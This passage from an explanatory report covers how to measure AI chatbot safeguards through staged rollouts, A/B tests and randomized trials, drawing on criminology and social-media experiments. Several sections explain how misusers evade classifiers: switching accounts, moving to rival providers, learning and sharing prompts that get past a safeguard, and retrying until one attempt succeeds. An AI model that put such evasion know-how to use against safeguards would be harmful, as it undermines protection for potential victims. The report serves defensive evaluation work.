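A constant gap doesn't prove that there is no interference. In the scam example, the safeguard protects victims in both groups equally, so the gap between them is zero at every step while total harm falls. Small samples can also hide interference. With the agent check, the gap grows from 20 to 30 per 100,000 between the 25% and 50% steps. With a week of data from two million accounts at each step, this change of 10 has a standard error of about 6, so the developer would probably miss it. Detecting it with 80%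 power would take about six million accounts.

### Estimating full deployment from the early steps

Cortez and colleagues use the rollout to estimate the effect of full deployment without knowing who affects whom. They look at average harm across all accounts at each step, rather than the gap between the groups. If this average follows a simple curve as the share of accounts with the safeguard rises, the developer can extend the curve to 100%.

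They assume that the curve is a polynomial whose degree, β, depends on how many people's assignments combine to produce an effect. If each person's assignment separately adds to or subtracts from other people's harm, β is 1 and the curve is a straight line. The agent check has an extra effect when both agents in a pair have it, so β is 2 and the curve is a quadratic. Fitting a polynomial of degree β requires measurements at β + 1 different shares, counting the measurement at 0% before the rollout.

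In the agent example, the averages are 100, 92.5 and 80 at shares of 0%, 25% and 50%. Lagrange interpolation, a standard formula for the polynomial through a set of points, turns the forecast into a weighted sum of these averages. The weight on the average at share xₜ is the product, over the other shares xₛ, of

(1 − xₛ) / (xₜ − xₛ)

For the 25% step, this gives (1 − 0)(1 − 0.5) / [(0.25 − 0)(0.25 − 0.5)] = −8. The other two weights are 3 and 6, so the forecast of harm at full deployment is

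3(100) − 8(92.5) + 6(80) = 40

This is the correct answer, and subtracting the starting rate of 100 gives the full-deployment effect of −60.

The large weights magnify noise. If the three averages are independent and equally noisy, the forecast's variance is 3² + 8² + 6² = 109 times that of one average, so its standard error is more than ten times as large. With a week of data from two million accounts at each step, the estimated effect is −60 with a 95% margin of error of about 42. The difference in means at the 50% step has a margin of only 8, but its estimate of −30 is half the true effect.

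Extrapolating from smaller steps gives a much noisier estimate. With data at 0%, 5% and 10%, the weights are 171, −360 and 190, and they multiply the variance by about 195,000. A developer can't use this method to predict full deployment from the first few days of a cautious rollout.

A simpler curve reduces noise but can introduce bias. A straight line through the 0% and 50% averages multiplies the variance by only 5, but it predicts 60 harmful cases per 100,000 at full deployment instead of 40. Cortez and colleagues recommend a low degree when the true degree is unknown. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) combines a rollout with clustering and finds that some knowledge of who affects whom may improve the estimate.

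#### How changes in traffic can ruin the forecast

The method combines averages from different weeks, so it loses the protection of a concurrent control group. Suppose that during the 25% step, a news story raises harm by 5 cases per 100,000 among all accounts. The weight on that step is −8, so the forecast falls by 40, to zero, and the safeguard appears to eliminate harm. If the same increase happens during the 50% step, the forecast rises by 30, to 70, and the safeguard appears half as effective as it is.

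Cortez and colleagues suggest tracking people whom the treatment has not yet affected and subtracting their change over time. This works when few people have the treatment and each person affects few others. At the 50% step of a chatbot rollout, the safeguard may already affect the control accounts, so subtracting their trend could remove part of the effect the developer wants to measure. Separate regions that stay at 0% would be a better comparison, provided that harm there and in the rollout regions would have followed the same trend without the safeguard.

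#### Choosing between explanations

A developer may have several theories about how users affect each other. For example, prompts might spread mainly between colleagues or between members of the same online forum. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, use the rollout to choose between such theories. They turn each theory into a statistical model, leave out one step of the rollout, fit the models to the other steps, and check how well each model predicts the omitted step. They repeat this for every step and choose the model with the smallest average squared error.

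In simulations with 1,000 units and a rollout that reached 50% in five equal steps, the method chose the wrong model 12.6% of the time. When the share of treated units was fixed at 50% for the same number of periods, so that exposure to treated neighbours never varied, the error rate was 81.2%. Adding individual differences and changes over time raised the error rate for the staged rollout to 19.6%, because shifts in traffic can look like spillovers.

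None of these methods can detect an effect that begins only above the largest share tested. Boyarsky and colleagues give the example of interference that appears when 51% of units have the treatment, in a rollout that stops at 50%. A review queue could easily behave this way. If reviewers can handle alerts from at most 60% of accounts, the monitor will work equally well at every step up to 50% and then deteriorate at full deployment. The developer can discover this at the 50% step by sending alerts from treatment accounts to only half of the reviewers, which gives those reviewers the same workload they would have at full deployment.

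## What happens when attackers respond to the safeguard?

Most of the interference described so far is accidental, but misusers interfere deliberately because they want what the safeguard withholds. An adaptive adversary is a person or group that notices a safeguard and changes behaviour in response. A scammer who gets a refusal on one account may try a second account, a rival's product or a new approach. Which one they try depends on what they have learned and whether a version with weaker protection is still available.

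An A/B test treats Y(1), an account's outcome with the safeguard, as fixed. But an attacker's Y(1) can be very different during the test, when half of all accounts lack the safeguard, than a year later, when every account has it.

### Attackers with several accounts

The hash function described earlier assigns each account separately, so one person's accounts can land in different groups. If a share q of accounts has the safeguard, someone with k accounts has a 1 − qᵏ chance of having at least one without it. At the 50% step, a person with five accounts has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵).

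| Share of accounts with the safeguard | 1 account | 5 accounts | 20 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |

(Each figure is the chance of holding at least one unprotected account.)

Misuse can therefore move from treatment accounts to control accounts. This is one form of displacement, in which a safeguard blocks harm in one place and the harm reappears in another. Suppose scammers get 1,000 harmful replies a week from a chatbot, and a new classifier would stop 40% of them if the scammers had no easier option.

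| Situation | Harmful replies with the classifier | Harmful replies without it | Total | Reduction the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the classifier | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Half have it, nobody moves | 300 | 500 | 800 | 40% |
| Half have it, blocked requests move | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 57% |
| Half have it, all scammers move | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Everyone has it | 600 | – | 600 | – |

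In the fourth row, even scammers who could have got past the classifier with some effort switch to control accounts, because that is easier. The test makes the safeguard look perfect, although total harm stays the same. Neither figure predicts the 40% fall in harm once no accounts have the weaker version.

The distortion grows as the rollout widens. If the classifier stops a share e of misuse and all of the blocked misuse moves to control accounts, the harm rate in the control group is multiplied by

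1 + eq/(1 − q)

With e at 40%, the control rate rises by 4% at the 10% step, and the test shows a 43% reduction, close to the truth. When 90% of accounts have the classifier, the control rate is 4.6 times its original level and the test shows an 87% reduction. Estimates from the early steps are the least distorted, but they are based on less data than later ones.

The test can instead understate the safeguard's effect if a refusal on one account discourages someone from misusing any account. If that lowered the control group's count from 500 to 400, the test would show a 25% reduction instead of 40%.

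### Giving up, moving and learning

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of behaviour as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier. Contestant knows the classifier and can change an input, at a cost, before Jury classifies it. Contestant does this only if a favourable decision is worth more than the cost.

The same reasoning explains why attackers respond differently as a rollout proceeds. Suppose a scam is worth $100 to the scammer, a second account costs $5 in money and effort, switching to a rival's product costs $40, and learning to get past the classifier costs $150. During the test, the scammer uses a second account. After full deployment, they switch to the rival's product. If the rival adds a similar classifier, they give up, at least until someone shares a method that brings the cost of learning below $100.

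| Response | Likely timing | Effect on the test | After full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Days for casual misusers, longer for persistent ones | A real benefit, possibly in both groups | Lasts if the motive fades |
| Moving to another account | Minutes or hours | Exaggerates the benefit | Stops, because every account has the safeguard |
| Moving to another provider | Days or weeks | Looks the same as giving up | Continues, outside the developer's data |
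| Learning | Weeks or months, or less if people share methods | Barely visible in a short test | Shrinks the benefit until the developer updates the safeguard |

These timings are guesses based on the effort each response takes. Whether scammers give up or change provider matters most to victims. If the classifier stops 400 of 1,000 harmful replies a week and scammers get 300 of those 400 from a rival instead, the developer correctly reports a 40% fall on its own product, but the scammers receive only 10% fewer harmful replies.

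### Why two weeks can mislead about a year

Two hypothetical safeguards are each deployed to everyone. Safeguard A stops 80% of misuse at first, but its effect halves every 26 weeks as attackers learn. Safeguard B stops 30% at first, but 10% of the remaining misuse disappears each month as frustrated misusers leave.

| | First two weeks | End of the year | Average over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
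| Safeguard A | 78% | 20% | 43% |
| Safeguard B | 32% | 80% | 60% |

(Each figure is the reduction in misuse.)

A developer that chose between them on a two-week test would pick the worse one.

Effects do fade like this in practice. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) describes a scheme in India that monitored whether government nurses came to work and punished the worst absentees. It was extremely effective at first. The local health administration then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", and after 18 months the scheme had no effect.

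*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) documents how fish vendors in Chile learned to respond to inspections. Chile bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September. In 2015, the researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups of market vendors to visits from inspectors, who could fine a vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. Mystery shoppers then tried to buy hake.

Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the shoppers also counted hake that vendors hid or claimed to have frozen before the ban, the drop was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Evasion grew week by week, and by the end of the month nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding or freezing it. Vendors visited twice a week seemed to learn to evade inspections faster than those visited once, although the difference in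 sales between the two groups could be due to chance.

Some vendors in the control group also learned to evade inspections. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one hid or froze their hake, compared with none in markets farther away. In a chatbot rollout, control users could similarly learn about a new classifier before it reaches them, and may already know how to respond when it does.

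### The theory of performative prediction

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are applied to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a new model's error after deployment into two parts. Let φ be the old model, θ the new one, and D(φ) and D(θ) the behaviour that each produces in the population. Then

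Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures how well the new model handles people who still behave as they did under the old one. The bracketed term is the change caused by their response to the new model. If a new classifier would let through 200 of last month's harmful requests, but 600 a month once attackers have adjusted, the first term is 200 and the bracketed term is +400.

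Testing a safeguard on recorded attacks can only estimate its effect before attackers adapt, because the recorded attacks can't change in response. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which evaluates a fraud detection system, relies mainly on such tests because a company can't deliberately let known attacks through to create a control group. A live rollout captures some of the attackers' response, but only what happens during the test, while many accounts are still unprotected.

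Developers often deal with changing behaviour by retraining on recent data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a stable model, meaning one that further retraining would not change. Let ε measure how much behaviour shifts when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly the loss's gradient depends on the data. If ε is smaller than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is one half, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance. If ε is larger than γ/β, retraining may never settle.

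A stable model may also lead to more harm than another model would once people had adjusted to it. A developer who checks the stable model against current data finds no reason to change it, because it is the best fit to the behaviour it produces. Finding the better model can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for some assumptions about the effort manipulation takes, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can find even a locally optimal classifier in every case.

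The theory has had at least one large field test. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment in which 1,557 people in Kenya earned money if an app classified them as, for example, high earners based on how they used their phones. When participants learned how the app made its decisions, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. Performance fell by about 8% for a model designed to account for manipulation, which gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake, such as sending text messages. Attackers also remember what worked, so a safeguard that a developer withdraws and later restores may be weaker the second time. The basic theory leaves this out because it assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same behaviour.

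### Does crime move when the police do?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, and their results disagree. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010) examined two small areas of Jersey City that got extra police, one known for prostitution and the other for drugs and violent crime. Trained observers made more than 6,000 20-minute visits to these areas and the blocks around them, which got no extra police. Observed prostitution fell by almost 70% in the first month in one area, and observed drug activity fell by 55% in the other.

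Crime didn't move to the surrounding blocks. Prostitution there also fell, by 38–64% after adjusting for citywide trends. Drug activity fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount. The study was not randomized. The researchers chose both areas and had no comparison areas, so they relied on the adjustment for citywide trends in place of a control group.

Their interviews help explain the result. Only three prostitutes and six of the 51 people arrested at the drug site reported moving elsewhere. Many lived nearby, and dealers feared violence if they entered someone else's territory. Offenders also didn't know where the extra policing ended. But changes in method were fairly common, such as arranging meetings with clients in advance to stay off the street.

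*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test in Bogotá, which randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting, both, or neither. The paper's best estimate is that the interventions prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, while reported crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. The interval for the citywide total includes zero, so the result is weak evidence that crime rose, but much stronger evidence that the programme did not cut total crime by more than 2–3%.

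Property crime rose by an estimated 990, while violent crime fell by 177. The difference between these effects is statistically significant, although the fall in violent crime alone is not. Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who plans a theft will still want to steal and go elsewhere, while a violent impulse may pass.

Scale may explain part of the disagreement between the Bogotá and Jersey City results. Bogotá had almost 78,000 other streets within 250 metres of the experimental ones. The estimated displacement was about one extra crime per 90 of those streets over eight months, which observers on a few blocks could not detect. Misuse spread thinly across many accounts or providers would be just as hard to detect.

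### Where the comparison with AI misuse fails

The Jersey City result is a poor guide to whether attackers will switch accounts, because switching doesn't expose them to rival dealers or unfamiliar neighbours. The distinction between planned and impulsive crime in Bogotá may be more applicable. A fraud operation will probably look for another way around the safeguard, while a person who asks in a moment of anger for help harassing an ex-partner may drop the idea after a refusal. No study cited here tests this for AI.

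Once someone posts a prompt that gets past a safeguard, thousands of people can also copy it the same day, whereas a burglar who works out a patrol schedule can use it on only a few streets. Someone seeking dangerous instructions needs only one good answer, while a drug dealer needs a safe corner every night. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 500 times has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguard protects against a persistent attacker only if something else, such as an account ban, limits the number of attempts.

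An AI developer can end displacement between accounts by giving every account the same classifier, so that attackers can't avoid it by switching accounts. No city can do the same for displacement between streets, because police can't increase patrols everywhere. Bogotá, for example, couldn't double patrols on all of its 136,984 streets.

A 2017 experiment on Instagram is a closer comparison. It targeted commercial services that ran customers' accounts to gain them followers and likes. Instagram divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, it blocked suspicious activity in one group, let follows through in another but quietly removed them a day later, and left a control group alone. The services reacted to blocked follows immediately by cutting their activity to just below the level that triggered a block, but they never reacted to the delayed removals.

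Instagram then extended the countermeasures to 90% of accounts. Over the next months, the services moved their blocked activity to where the countermeasures didn't apply. One service nevertheless stopped taking new payments because it could no longer deliver. A six-week result would have missed both the evasion and the closure.

### What developers can do about it

#### Assigning linked accounts together

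A developer can put all accounts that appear to belong to one person in the same group, which is a form of cluster randomization. If it links all five of an attacker's accounts, the chance that the attacker has at least one unprotected account at the 50% step falls from 97% to 50%. If it links four and misses the fifth, the chance is 75%. The method works best on people who don't try to hide the connection, so it removes casual account-switching from the comparison but not switching by the most determined attackers.

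#### Hiding the assignment

Attackers can't move to the control group if they don't know who is in it. Unpredictable enforcement worked better in Chile, where inspections on an irregular schedule cut hake sales of all kinds by 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for a fixed schedule. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of drink-driving checkpoint in the Indian state of Rajasthan: those that stayed at the best location and those that rotated among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* attributes the difference to drivers who learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads.

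A chatbot refusal is hard to hide from attackers. Monitors and delayed account bans are easier to conceal, but they let the conversation continue. That may be acceptable for spam, which a company can delete later, but it doesn't help with requests for dangerous instructions, because the harm happens when the user reads the answer.

#### Keeping a long holdout

Only a long test can reveal a slow decline. The researchers in Rajasthan kept measuring after the last checkpoint, so they could tell that the effect took about 91 days to disappear. But in a long test, the holdout accounts can end up as the only ones without the classifier, and misuse can concentrate in them. In the earlier example, if all blocked misuse moved to a 1% holdout, the harm rate there would be about 41 times its old level, and the classifier would appear to stop 98.5% of misuse instead of 40%. A developer can reduce this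 problem by regularly drawing a new random holdout, but each account then spends too little time in it to show long-term effects.

#### Tracking total harm

Attackers who move between accounts don't change the product's total, so developers should report the total next to the difference between groups. At the 50% step in the scam example, the total should fall from 1,000 to 800 a week if nobody moves. If it stays at 1,000 while the gap between groups is large, displacement is a likely explanation. Another sign of displacement is a control group that gets worse at each step. Han and colleagues at LinkedIn developed a test that can check whether the gap between groups is growing.

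Totals have no concurrent control group, so ordinary variation limits which changes can be detected. If the weekly count varies by 10% for unrelated reasons, comparing four weeks before the step with four weeks after gives a standard error of about 70, which is small enough to detect a fall of 200. Detecting a change in a rarer harm would take far longer. The total also excludes misuse that moves to another company. Detecting that requires data from outside the product, such as fraud reports to banks or the police, or an agreement between providers to share their observations.

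#### Commissioning red teams

Red teams, unlike a staged rollout, can measure how hard the safeguard is to defeat when no weaker version is available and the attacker has time to learn. Anthropic, for example, had outside testers spend thousands of hours attacking its classifiers. Testers should attack the version that everyone will eventually have, and the developer should record how long each successful attack takes and whether other testers can reuse the method.

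The developer can also randomize the testers. Suppose 20 teams attack the old version for a week and 20 attack the new one, with no contact between the groups. If 16 teams succeed against the old version and 4 against the new, the success rates differ by 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35 to 85. Forty teams are enough because testers chosen for their skill often succeed.

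If none of 30 red teams succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate among similar teams is still about 10%, by the rule of three, and real attackers may be more patient or more numerous. Red teaming also can't estimate how many attackers a product has or how many would give up after the first refusal, while a rollout gives some information about both.

### What a rollout can still show

None of this affects people who aren't trying to get around the safeguard. Someone in distress who asks a chatbot about suicide is unlikely to open five accounts to find the one without a helpline banner, so the self-harm experiment remains informative. Measures of needless refusals, response times and complaints from ordinary users also remain informative.

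A rollout can also measure unskilled misuse, such as impulsive requests from people who have one account and stop when the model refuses. To study these users separately while preserving the randomization, the developer can classify accounts using only data from before the rollout, such as account age and apparent links to other accounts.

A result measured among unskilled users applies only to them. Suppose they produce 95% of harmful replies and a classifier stops 60% of those, while determined attackers produce the other 5% and soon get past it. The rollout would correctly show that harmful replies fell by at least 57%. But if the attackers' replies caused most of the damage, most of the damage would continue.

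## What have randomized tests of live safety features found?

Most published experiments on safety features involve ordinary users, not determined attackers. The longest record comes from social media companies, which were testing these features on human-written posts before ChatGPT existed. The evidence on AI chatbots is newer and much more limited.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider an offensive reply

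In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post an offensive reply in English. It showed the draft and let the user post, edit or delete it. The first time a user wrote a reply that Twitter's classifier scored as offensive, Twitter randomly assigned them to a group that got the prompt or one that didn't (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico 2021, *Reconsidering Tweets*). The experiment therefore excluded people whom the prompt could never have affected. Over six weeks, 219,052 users entered it, half in each group.

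Control users sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies and treatment users sent 5.80, which is 6.4% fewer. The paper's standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9% for this reduction. The total number of replies didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that the prompt discouraged people from replying in general.

The same classifier triggered the prompt and measured the outcome, a weakness discussed earlier. Before the experiment, human annotators had agreed with the classifier on 95% of the replies it selected. But the researchers also examined 100 replies that users had edited after a prompt, and in 18 of them the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. The classifier might miss a disguised insult, and the reply would then count as an improvement.

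Disguised insults probably explain little of the result, based on a rough check using the paper's other figures. Treatment users wrote an average of 1.94 replies that qualified for the prompt. They cancelled 9% of these and edited 22%, and annotators judged 34% of a sample of the edited replies not to be toxic. Cancelling and editing therefore removed about 0.32 offensive replies per user. Treatment users also wrote an average of 0.12 fewer qualifying replies than control users. The sum, 0.44, is close to the fall of 0.40 that the classifier recorded.

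Some of the effect outlasted the prompt. The treatment group had 12.9% fewer people who wrote five or more qualifying replies. However, users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, so a permanent prompt might have a smaller average effect than the six-week test found.

Katsaros and colleagues also found that 2.9% of other people's replies to prompted posts were offensive in the treatment group, compared with 3.1% in the control group (p = 0.02). This comparison is weaker than the main one because treatment users had withdrawn or reworded some of their posts, so the remaining posts were no longer comparable to the control group's. The experiment couldn't show why people changed or kept their replies, or how they felt about the prompt.

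A later study suggests that a general message is not enough. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 participants a simulated news feed. Some first saw one of seven messages, such as an appeal to empathy or a reminder of what other people consider acceptable. None of the messages significantly changed how much participants engaged with harmful content. Twitter's prompt may have worked because it appeared as users were posting and referred to a particular reply, although the two studies also measured different behaviour.

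### Posted rules on Reddit

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias) reports a 2016 experiment on whether displaying a community's rules would reduce harassment. A Reddit community for discussing science, with 13.5 million subscribers, randomly assigned 2,190 discussions to open with or without an announcement of its rules. Each discussion was in effect a cluster, but someone could read the rules in one discussion and remember them in the next, which would make the measured effect too small.

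*A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that discussions with the announcement were 70% more likely to attract comments from newcomers, and that comments were 8% more likely to follow the rules.

The second figure is harder to interpret because participation also increased. Suppose newcomers would have written 100 comments without the announcement, 70 of which followed the rules. If the announcement produced 170 comments and raised the share that followed the rules from 70% to 75.6%, a relative increase of 8%, the number of comments breaking the rules would rise from 30 to about 41. The community might still prefer this, since it would also gain almost 60 acceptable comments. But moderators would have more comments to remove, and a developer that reported only the share would miss that increase.

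### Project Daisy

Project Daisy was Meta's attempt to make teenagers less anxious about how many likes their posts received. The prototype hid a post's like count from everyone except the person who posted it. Meta tested it on Instagram and, in Australia only, on Facebook. The results became public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents in 2021.

| Measure | Instagram | Facebook |
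|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | −0.23% (± 2.29) |
| Clicks on advertisements | −0.92% (± 0.30) | −0.43% (± 0.31) |
| Advertisements shown in the feed | −0.06% (± 0.19) | −0.29% (± 0.27) |

The Facebook test was too imprecise to rule out a revenue loss as large as Instagram's. Meta measured the benefits through surveys. Instagram users said hiding likes had helped them and others, and likes became less important to them. Teenagers on Facebook also reported benefits, but older users had worried little about likes to begin with. On both platforms, people found it harder to tell which posts were popular.

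Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching the feature on Instagram but called the decision "a judgment call". They recommended dropping it on Facebook, where it addressed an issue that was "not a top concern for people". Teenagers made up about 5% of Facebook's users, so even a large benefit to them would barely change the average across all users. A test of a safeguard meant for a small group should use the effect on that group as its main outcome.

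Instagram launched the feature in May 2021, 14 months later than planned, and left it off by default. The tests therefore don't show the effect of the released version. That effect depends on how many people turned the setting on, and the teenagers who worried most about likes may not have been the ones who did.

### A crisis referral tested on an app's ordinary users

The closest published parallel to the self-harm classifier in the running example comes from Koko, an app for anonymous peer support over a messaging service. Koko used machine learning to find posts by people in crisis, but its chatbot followed fixed rules and did not generate text. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short extra exchange would make people more likely to use the crisis services the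 app recommended.

Koko assigned all 39,450 people who signed up between August 10 and September 20, 2017, to groups using a number calculated from each account's identifier. The analysis included the 1,580 whose posts Koko identified as signs of a crisis. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. The chatbot then asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to use one. Those who answered "not likely" could choose a reason from a menu and read a short reply. For example, people who feared a police visit read that fewer than 1% of cases lead to one.

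Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had used any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes. The ratio is 1.23, with a 95% interval of 1.03 to 1.46.

Only 41% of people answered. Counting everyone who didn't answer as not having used a service gives shares of 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points (interval about 0.6 to 8.2). The paper gives the ratio of these shares as 1.20, but its percentages imply 1.27. The groups answered at nearly the same rate, which makes a large bias less likely. However, people at high risk seemed slightly less likely to answer, so the result may apply less well to them.

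The trial relied on people's own reports and didn't measure whether the services helped them. It also couldn't separate the effect of the replies from that of simply being asked about one's plans. It covered only people whom Koko identified, and Koko's classifier detected 64% of crisis posts, so many people who could have benefited never reached the extra exchange.

The trial obtained about one answer for every 60 sign-ups, which shows how quickly a sample shrinks when the outcome is what people do after leaving the app. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, a usability study of a later smartphone adaptation, had less encouraging results. People could use the tool easily, but few of them turned to crisis services.

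Evidence that today's chatbots give crisis referrals is much easier to find than evidence that the referrals work. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to people in crisis, found that general-purpose models gave a referral in 82.9% of tests involving suicidal thoughts, compared with 5.4% for companion apps. These rates don't measure whether people use the referrals. Every Koko user in crisis saw one, but most of the control users who answered had not used it.

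### Trials with recruited participants

Researchers have also tested chatbot safety features on people who signed up for a study. These participants agree to answer surveys and let researchers read their conversations, so the studies can measure things that a rollout can't. But participants know that researchers are watching, and few are likely to be in crisis or planning misuse.

#### A generative mental health chatbot

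Woebot Health randomly assigned 160 adults to two versions of its mental health chatbot for two weeks in late 2023. One followed fixed rules, and the other used a language model for parts of the conversation. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) found similar satisfaction scores in both groups (23.5 and 24.0). The language-model version correctly interpreted 98% of the problems users described, compared with 69% for the rules-based version.

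The generative version's safeguards included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, a filter for harmful content and a classifier for off-topic messages. Staff reviewed all 2,207 generated responses and found that none broke the predefined rules. One reply told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which staff called undesirable but not a violation.

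The upper limit on violations, by the rule of three, is about 0.14% of responses if the responses are independent. Calculated per person, the limit is 3.7% of users, because only 81 people used the generative version. The trial also excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or reported suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent to act, so it provides little evidence about the people for whom a failure would be most dangerous.

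The randomized trial compared a language model that had the safeguards with a system that didn't need most of them, so it did not test the safeguards. Measuring their effect would require a third group with the same model and fewer safeguards. Campellone and colleagues suggest a study like this that would remove the safeguards layer by layer. The obvious first step would be a laboratory test with invented users.

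*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a larger pilot of another mental health chatbot, also judged its safeguards by review. The chatbot's classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed all of them. The clinicians found no missed crises in a random sample of 1,200 sessions. The miss rate could still be as high as 0.25%, or about 19 sessions, in which case the classifiers would have caught only four in five crises. The review is useful evidence about detection, but it can't show whether detection improved anyone's outcome.

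#### Warnings about the chatbot's answers

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that adds warnings to ChatGPT and Claude conversations when another AI model detects a problem, such as flattery or an invented fact. The researchers recruited 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The extension recorded problems without showing warnings for one week, then showed warnings the next week.

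Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour didn't clearly change. The study had no concurrent control group, so even a clear change would have been weak evidence that the warnings worked. Participants could earn up to $40 for rating at least 25 warnings, or all of them if fewer appeared, which gave them a reason to read warnings that ordinary users might ignore. The extension flagged about 43% of responses in the first week and 44% in the second, so often that ordinary users would probably soon get used to ignoring the warnings.

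#### Different ways to refuse

Chatbots can refuse a request bluntly, explain the refusal, suggest something else or give general information without usable details. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches with a full answer. They gave 480 recruited participants an invented motive, either harmless or malicious, and showed them pre-written replies to a request. Each participant rated eight replies.

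Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a blunt refusal. But participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, so a developer would never refuse if it chose its refusal policy by user ratings alone.

Participants in the study gave opinions on replies to requests they had not made, so it can't show whether a real user would accept the reply, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. A live experiment could assign accounts to two refusal styles that withhold the same details, then count repeated attempts and harmful replies. Both groups would have the same protection on the first request, so any difference would come from what people did next.

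#### Companion chatbots

Other randomized trials study the effects of chatbot use itself. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games, and examined the effects on their social lives. The month-long study of 981 people mentioned earlier, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was also a randomized experiment on chatbot use and well-being. Trials like these can establish whether there is a harm to prevent, but not which change to the product would prevent it, because no group received a safeguard that another lacked.

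### Safeguards released without a published trial

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), the company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. The reminders would be easy to test, since long sessions are common and the feature can be turned on account by account. Choosing an outcome to measure is harder, because shorter sessions would show that people noticed the reminder but not that they were better off.

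The law already requires some safeguards whose effects are in doubt. New York and California have responded to deaths linked to chatbots with legislation, and some laws require companion apps to remind users that they are not talking to a human. Laestadius, a public health researcher quoted in the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, argues that a reminder could make an isolated person feel even more alone. Her argument is not a trial result, but it makes harm plausible enough to test. Developers could still randomize the wording or timing of a required reminder within legal limits.

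A search found no randomized tests of refusal policies, misuse classifiers or monitors on an AI product's ordinary users. The search was limited and did not systematically cover developers' own publications, so it may have missed some. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. The public learned the details of the GPT-4o A/B test only because the launch went wrong, and Project Daisy's results came from a leak.

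| Kind of safeguard | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Prompt before posting | Randomized test on ordinary Twitter users |
| Posted community rules | Randomized test in ordinary Reddit discussions |
| Blocking or removing automated activity | The six-week Instagram experiment described earlier |
| Help with using a crisis referral | Randomized test on ordinary Koko users |
| Style of refusal | Recruited participants rating pre-written replies |
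| Warnings about a chatbot's answers | Before-and-after study of recruited users |
| Break reminders and "not human" reminders | No randomized test found |
| Chatbot refusal policies, misuse classifiers and monitors | No randomized test on ordinary users found |

### How large the effects are

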